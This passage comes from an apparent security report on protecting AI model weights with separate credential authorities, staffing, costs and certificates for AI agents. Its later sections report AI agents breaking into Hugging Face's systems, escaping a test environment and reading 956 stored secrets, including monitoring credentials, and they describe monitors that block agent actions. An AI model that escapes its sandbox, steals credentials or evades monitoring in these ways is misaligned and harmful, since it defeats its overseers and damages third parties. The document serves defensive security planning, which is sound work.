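### What AI companies have published

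When Anthropic tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorization for access to model weights, a list of approved software for staff devices and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Anthropic did not intend these protections to stop state programs that specifically targeted the company.

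OpenAI's 2024 description of its research systems, which Maginative summarized, says that several people had to approve access to stored weights. It does not show whether the Entra ID directory that protected the weights also handled email.

The other three companies have mostly published goals. In 2025, Google DeepMind linked the security it recommended for its models to RAND's levels. Meta said it would limit access to a small number of experts if it judged that a model posed a critical risk, and xAI said its security was enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing.

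None of these statements describes an identity provider or certificate authority that serves only the weights. This is weak evidence about what the companies do, because security teams have good reason to keep the design of their login systems private and the statements may be out of date. The public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI uses separate credentials for its weights.

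The SL5 draft acknowledges contributions from Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's top security executive. But it says contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it, so their names are not evidence that either company follows the draft.

### Company claims and outside checks

OpenAI is cutting some training runs off from direct internet access to reduce unauthorized access to its data and systems, according to *«OpenA» تغلق منافذ التدريب الحساسة*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Okaz is a secondhand source, and the change it describes is to the network rather than to credentials. Staff could still log in to an isolated training system with their ordinary company accounts if the training network is connected to the company network.

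OpenAI paused its largest training run and added safeguards after one of its models, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechRadar's *Why governance and visibility are the real defense against AI sovereignty risks* criticized the company for deciding on its own what the incident required. The article's author runs a security company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism also applies to companies' statements about credentials, since an outsider cannot confirm from a company's description that the servers holding its model weights reject ordinary logins.

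A company can directly test whether its enclave uses separate credentials. At SL3, RAND recommends that companies give an outside team real employee credentials and have it attack the interface to the weights and the authentication system in front of it. The team could try to enter the enclave with a valid corporate login, or with a new account it creates with administrator rights at the ordinary identity provider. The second attempt is the more important test, because an ordinary employee's login may fail only because it lacks permission. If the enclave refused an account that had every permission the ordinary provider could grant, the company would have good evidence that the enclave's credentials were separate.

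## Which practices an AI company could adopt, and at what cost

To pass such a test, a company needs a credential issuer that serves only the enclave. Nine practices from the classified networks show how to build and run one. A company can copy five unchanged, but the other four need a substitute for something the government supplies. Three further protections depend on state power.

| Practice | Threat it addresses | What replaces the government part | Main cost | Verdict |
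|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate root with an offline key | Credentials forged through the ordinary identity provider | Nothing to replace | Hardware to hold the keys | Copy |
| Approved enclave account before any token | A token for someone with no work in the enclave | Nothing to replace | Minutes of a manager's time | Copy |
| Separate credentials for issuers | An issuer's key hijacked through her email | Nothing to replace | An extra token each and a dedicated workstation at each site | Copy |
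| Two-person control of issuing keys | One corrupt or compromised operator | Nothing to replace | Three operators, to allow for absence | Copy |
| Rehearsed mass revocation | False credentials that survive a breach | Nothing to replace | One drill a year | Copy |
| Second, visibly different token | A stolen ordinary card or session | A certified commercial token | One per user, plus spares | Adapt |
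| Enrollment in person with a signed record | A token issued to an impostor | A passport, personnel records and a colleague | 30 to 60 minutes per person | Adapt |
| Independent auditor | Abuse or neglect by issuing staff | An outside firm that reports to the board | Audit fees | Adapt |
| Repeated identity proofing | Access that outlasts the need for it | A yearly review of every account | Minutes per user each year | Adapt |
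| Clearance investigation | A spy whom the company hires | Private vetting, only in part | Legal advice and slower hiring | Cannot copy |
| Citizens-only rule for issuers | Foreign pressure on issuing staff | Limits based on role and conduct | Closer supervision | Cannot copy |
| Criminal penalties for leaking state secrets | An insider tempted to leak | Trade secret law and contracts, only in part | Legal work | Cannot copy |

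### Practices a company can copy

Staff keep an offline root certificate authority switched off and locked away, and use it mainly to sign a certificate for the issuing authority, which stays online and handles daily requests. The Committee on National Security Systems lets a root publish its list of revoked certificates as rarely as every 31 days, but an issuing authority must publish one daily.

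An offline root makes it easier to recover if an intruder steals the issuing authority's key, though it does not prevent the theft. Staff switch on the root, revoke the issuing authority's certificate and sign a new one. Users need new certificates, but the enclave's servers still trust the same root. If the root's own key leaks, administrators have to replace the root on every server.

A company also has to guard against losing its keys. Under the committee's rules, if a disaster destroys every copy of an issuing authority's key, the agency must rebuild the authority and reissue every user's certificate. Keeping a copy at another site avoids this. Staff must store the code that activates a key-holding device apart from the device, so that a burglar who takes one doesn't also get the other.

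An RA officer cannot create a working identity alone if an account must exist before a token is issued and someone else creates the accounts. A company can strengthen this rule by having managers sign access requests with their own enclave tokens, so that an intruder who controls the ordinary identity provider cannot forge their approval.

Registration authority (RA) officers need a token that they use only for issuing credentials, on a workstation used for nothing else. The committee lets one operator, one other RA officer or two trusted agents verify the identity of a new RA officer. A company could require two people for every such check, since new RA officers are few and each can approve any user.

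In the revocation drill, staff cancel the certificates of a group of users on a normal working day. They measure how long it takes for every server to refuse the old certificates, which tests the servers, and how long it is before everyone in the group can work again, which tests the registration staff. In the Pentagon's 2021 test, some servers were too slow to check revocations.

### Practices that need a substitute

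The enclave's token should look different from the device staff use for ordinary logins. If staff use a USB security key for email and a smart card for the enclave, neither fits in the other's reader. This mainly prevents mistakes, because the separate root already makes the enclave reject the wrong device.

In-person enrollment is harder to adapt because a company has no clearance database, and its personnel records usually sit on the ordinary network, where an intruder might edit them. A cheap safeguard is to have a colleague who has worked with the applicant attend the appointment and sign the record too. An impostor with a convincing passport and a false personnel file would then also need to deceive or recruit the colleague.

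Government auditors can close a registration office that fails an audit. No outside body has that power over the staff who issue a company's credentials, so the board would have to give the auditor the right to suspend them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its employees'. Such evaluators could check who can log in to an enclave, but any who needed to work inside it would add to the number of insiders.

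A company could ask managers every year whether each person still needs their account, and repeat the in-person identity check every three years, when the certificates expire. The yearly question probably removes more risk, because people's jobs change, while repeating the identity check catches only impostors whom the first check missed.

An AI company has no substitute for a clearance investigation, so it has to rely more on limiting the number of enclave accounts and on the two-person rule for operations that could copy the model weights.

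### A design for 300 people at two sites

Suppose a company has 200 people with enclave accounts in San Francisco and 100 in London. The weights stay in San Francisco because the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues confines each weight enclave to one building, though it allows other offices on the protected network around it. Under RAND's caps, at most 50 of the 300 people can have direct access to the weights.

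The estimate leaves out guarded rooms, workstations and the isolated network, which the company would need whoever issued its credentials. The prices and working times are assumptions for illustration, not quotations:

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| People who join, and people who leave, each year | 30 | 75 |
| Tokens lost or broken each year | 6 | 45 |
| Certificate renewals each year | 100 | 100 |
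| RA officer's time per visit | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| PIN resets each year, at 10 minutes each | 60 | 300 |
| Yearly account review, per user | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Maintenance of the issuing authority by two operators | 4 hours a month, one site | 4 hours a week, both sites |
| Log review | 8 hours a month | 40 hours a month |
| People who re-enroll in the yearly drill | 30 | 150 |
| Engineers who run the login servers and directory | 2 | 5 |
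| Cost of one person for a year (1,800 hours) | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Outside audit each year | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Price of a token | $50 | $100 |
| Devices that hold the authorities' keys, replaced every five years | 3 at $20,000 | 6 at $40,000 |

When someone leaves, staff spend 15 minutes collecting and destroying the token. In the high case, users also get a new token at each renewal.

In the low case, 11 people have a role in the system, nearly all part-time:

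- three operators in San Francisco
- one RA officer at each site
- two auditors
- two trusted agents at each site.

When the London officer is away, a trusted agent there checks the applicant and the San Francisco officer approves the certificate.

The high case has 24 people. London has its own three operators and a standby issuing authority. Each site has two daytime RA officers and five trusted agents, and San Francisco has two more RA officers on an evening shift.

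In the low case, the first order is for 370 tokens: 300 for users, 20 for issuers and administrators to use in privileged work, 20 kept in sealed bags as backups for on-call engineers, and 30 blanks kept in a cabinet. The high case needs 500, with 40 privileged tokens, 60 backups and 100 blanks. The company could buy the blanks from a second manufacturer so that one bad batch does not affect every token, but it would first need to test both models on every type of computer in the enclave.

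Enrolling everyone takes 150 hours of officer time in the low case and 300 in the high case. If each daytime officer sees people for six hours a day, enrollment takes about 17 working days in San Francisco and 8 in London in both cases. A third of the first certificates should expire after one year and another third after two, so that about 100 come up for renewal each year.

The yearly work after that is as follows:

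| Yearly work | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Visits for new, renewed and replacement tokens | 68 hours | 220 hours |
| PIN resets and departures | 18 hours | 69 hours |
| Account reviews | 25 hours | 75 hours |
| Maintenance of the issuing authority | 96 hours | 832 hours |
| Log review | 96 hours | 480 hours |
| Revocation drill | 15 hours | 150 hours |
| Evening registration shift | none | 2,920 hours |
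| Total hours | 318 | 4,746 |
| Full-time equivalent, with engineers | 2.2 people | 7.6 people |
| Total yearly cost | about $0.7 million | about $4.1 million |

The high case equals about 5 percent of the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4. The cost per user is about $2,400 in the low case and $13,800 in the high case, compared with roughly $59 for SIPRNet's central systems, which serve about 500,000 people. Tokens account for less than 1 percent of the cost in both cases.

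The number of engineers is the least certain assumption and affects the cost most. But a company with an isolated network already needs a login service inside it, so it would employ some of these engineers anyway. If it already employs all of them, the separate issuer adds only about $0.1 million a year in the low case and $1.6 million in the high case.

The Air Force's ratio of two auditors for 30 sites gives a rough check on the audit figures. For two sites, it would come to about 240 hours a year, which is between the low and high figures for log review. The comparison is loose because the Air Force's auditors inspect registration offices and do not read logs every month.

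### A token that fails at night

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco is fixing a failure in the enclave at 8 p.m. when her token stops working. London's RA officer will not be at work until 1 a.m. San Francisco time. Office hours at the two sites cover 16 hours of the day, so for the other eight, including when her token fails, neither site has an RA officer at work.

The company should not let her use her ordinary login as a fallback, because an attacker could then use it too. A colleague with a working token could type the commands while she advises, but must not lend it to her. If she is the only person who can do the work, two people can open the safe and give her the sealed backup. It already carries a certificate in her name, so she can log in even if the issuing authority is down. The two people record the opening, and an officer cancels the failed token's certificates the next morning.

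The backup tokens are far cheaper than the evening shift. In the high case, 45 tokens a year are lost or broken. If one in twenty of these failures happens during the uncovered hours, the shift would handle about two a year and cost about $0.8 million, while the 60 backup tokens cost $6,000. The company should drop the shift unless it needs night staff for other reasons.

The outage may also stop the issuing authority from publishing revocation lists. When the last list expires, servers that require a current one reject everybody, including the engineers trying to fix the fault. Under the committee's rules, a list issued daily expires 28 hours to seven days after issue. If the authority fails just before it would have published the next list, staff have between four hours and six days before the last one expires. A list valid for three days would give them 48 hours, but a server that downloaded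 a new list only when the old one expired could accept a stolen token for up to three days.

The committee allows a server's operator to accept certificates without current revocation data if the operator makes an informed decision to take that risk. A company should make that decision in advance and limit it to a few named engineers, rather than leave it to an administrator during an outage.

### A researcher whose background the company may not check

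Suppose a researcher joins the London site and the company can lawfully run only some of its usual checks, perhaps because the country she is moving from bars it from seeing her criminal record. She can still prove her identity with her passport, and her manager can still confirm that she needs an account, so only the vetting is incomplete.

Some countries limit the background checks an employer can run. If a company treats an employee from such a country as fully vetted, its standard falls to what the most restrictive country allows. If it refuses everyone from that country, it loses talent and may break discrimination law. It would do better to record in each employee's certificate which checks it has completed, much as the Committee on National Security Systems marks some allied certificates with "peer" identifiers.

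Servers could then let the researcher query the model through an interface that limits how much data leaves, but block her direct access to the weights. She could propose a sensitive operation, but a fully vetted colleague would have to approve it. The company should apply the same identifier to anyone with the same gaps, whatever their nationality. Its lawyers would still need to check the arrangement, because a rule that in practice restricted mainly one nationality could lead to a discrimination claim.

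Physical access is more expensive to control. Thiergart and colleagues require an escort for anyone who enters a room with protected information and lacks the highest vetting level. Escorting one specialist for four hours a day, 230 days a year, would take about half of an employee's working time. The company could do this for a few specialists, but not for 50.

### Thirty thousand agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic has not said how many of them work near model weights, so the figure serves here only as a stress test.

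The committee's rules cover software as well as machines, since a device certificate can name an application. Each AI agent would therefore need a human sponsor, as a SIPRNet machine does, and registration staff would have to confirm that the agent exists and that the sponsor is allowed to request a certificate for it.

Registration authority officers cannot approve a certificate for each agent. At five minutes per approval, 30,000 agents would take 2,500 hours. If the company kept 30,000 agents running and the average agent ran for four hours, it would need 180,000 certificates a day, which would take 15,000 hours to approve.

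They can approve types of agent instead:

1. A sponsor registers a profile, which lists the agent's task, the servers it may reach, how much data it may move and how many copies may run at once.
2. An RA officer approves the profile and signs a record, as for a device.
3. When a copy starts, a launch service obtains a certificate that lasts one hour and names the profile, the sponsor and the individual run.
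4. When the sponsor leaves or withdraws the profile, the service stops issuing certificates, and the last one expires within the hour.

SIPRNet's automatically enrolled machines are a precedent for step 3. The committee also restricts the names that each lower certificate authority may put in its certificates. Under the same restriction, an authority that served only agents could not create a credential in an engineer's name, even if an intruder took it over. If the company has 200 profiles and each needs two hours of review a year, the reviews add 400 hours, more than all the routine work in the low case.

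The data limits also need changing. RAND suggested a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher. If every agent had its own quota, 30,000 agents could move 30 TB a month, enough to copy a 1 TB model every day. All of a sponsor's agents should therefore share the sponsor's quota.

If the company's 300 enclave users sponsored all 30,000 agents, each would answer for 100 on average and could not watch them all. Anthropic uses automated monitoring for this. Mint reports that in August a monitor checked every action before execution and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. That would be about 71 per sponsor, few enough to read. A second monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, but only about 50 a week reached a human. The sponsor would therefore mainly be the person who has to explain what an agent did and who can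 shut it down.

Agents can also steal credentials. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into some of the company's own systems during the incident in which they attacked Hugging Face. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents had used a recently disclosed flaw to gain full control of a Linux machine beneath their test environment. Any long-lived password or key on a machine that agents can reach is at similar risk.

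Giving credentials short lifetimes helps, but not enough, because an automated attacker may need only seconds to use a stolen one. OpenAI's coding agent Codex used short-lived OAuth tokens, which let software act for a user, to work with code on GitHub, a code-hosting site. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) describes a flaw, found by BeyondTrust's researchers, that could have let an attacker steal those tokens. OAuth tokens were also the main route in the 2025 breach at Salesloft, a sales software company, which compromised more than 700 organizations, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*.

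An ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who copies it. A company can instead keep each agent's private key in a security chip on the machine where the agent runs, so a copied certificate won't work on another machine. An agent that takes over the machine could still use the key there until the certificate expires, so servers have to limit what the certificate gives access to. Servers that store model weights should refuse agent certificates. Agents don't need permission to read the weights, because inference servers can load them and return only the output.

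AI agents should not use engineers' logins, because an agent with an engineer's login could open everything she can, and no one could tell from the logs which of them had acted. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect most defenses against state attackers to help against it too, but their first draft includes no measures designed specifically for it.

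### Objections to adoption

Separate credentials could slow research. If each of the 300 users loses two minutes a day over 230 working days, the company loses 2,300 hours a year, or the work of about 1.3 people. At ten minutes a day it loses 11,500 hours, or the work of about 6.4 people, which is close to the number of staff needed to run the whole system in the high case. Most of the delay would come from the isolated network, where people have to change workstations and wait for someone to approve file transfers. Putting in a card and typing a PIN adds seconds. The company can reduce the loss by giving out fewer accounts. The loss would be larger than these figures if researchers give up on ideas because trying them takes too long.

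A company may also neglect its second system. Audits by the Cyber Defense Command found many critical faults in the Air Force's registration offices, and the CIA did not monitor user activity on its isolated development network. A neglected issuer could be easier to attack than a well-run commercial identity provider. The design above reduces this risk by having only two issuing sites, a yearly outside audit and a drill to test revocation. The company's main security team should also monitor the enclave's logs. A company that will not pay for these measures every year should not run its own certificate authority. It could instead open a second account with a commercial provider, with separate administrators and no link to the first. That would stop an intruder who had taken over the first account, but not one who had broken into the provider.

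Staff may work around the rules. Snowden's colleague let him use a certificate, CIA engineers shared administrator passwords, and troops carried files between networks on thumb drives, because the permitted route was slow or did not exist. A company can keep spare tokens, offer a quick, monitored way to move files, and treat each workaround as a sign that part of the official process is too slow. This will not stop every workaround, but it removes the most common excuse for them.

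The most serious objection is that separate credentials add little protection if staff can reach the enclave from their ordinary laptops. The enclave would still refuse a stolen company session or an account that an intruder created at the identity provider. But malware on an engineer's laptop could wait until she logged in with her enclave token and then act through her connection. An intruder who controls the identity provider may also control the tool that installs software on staff laptops, and could use it to install the malware.

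A company that cannot afford every improvement should first give enclave users dedicated workstations that administrators of the ordinary network cannot control, and limit how much data can leave the enclave. Separate credentials cost little once the isolated network exists, so they are worth adding at the same time if the company can staff them. Without the dedicated workstations, separate credentials protect against stolen logins but not against a determined intruder who already controls the company's ordinary systems.
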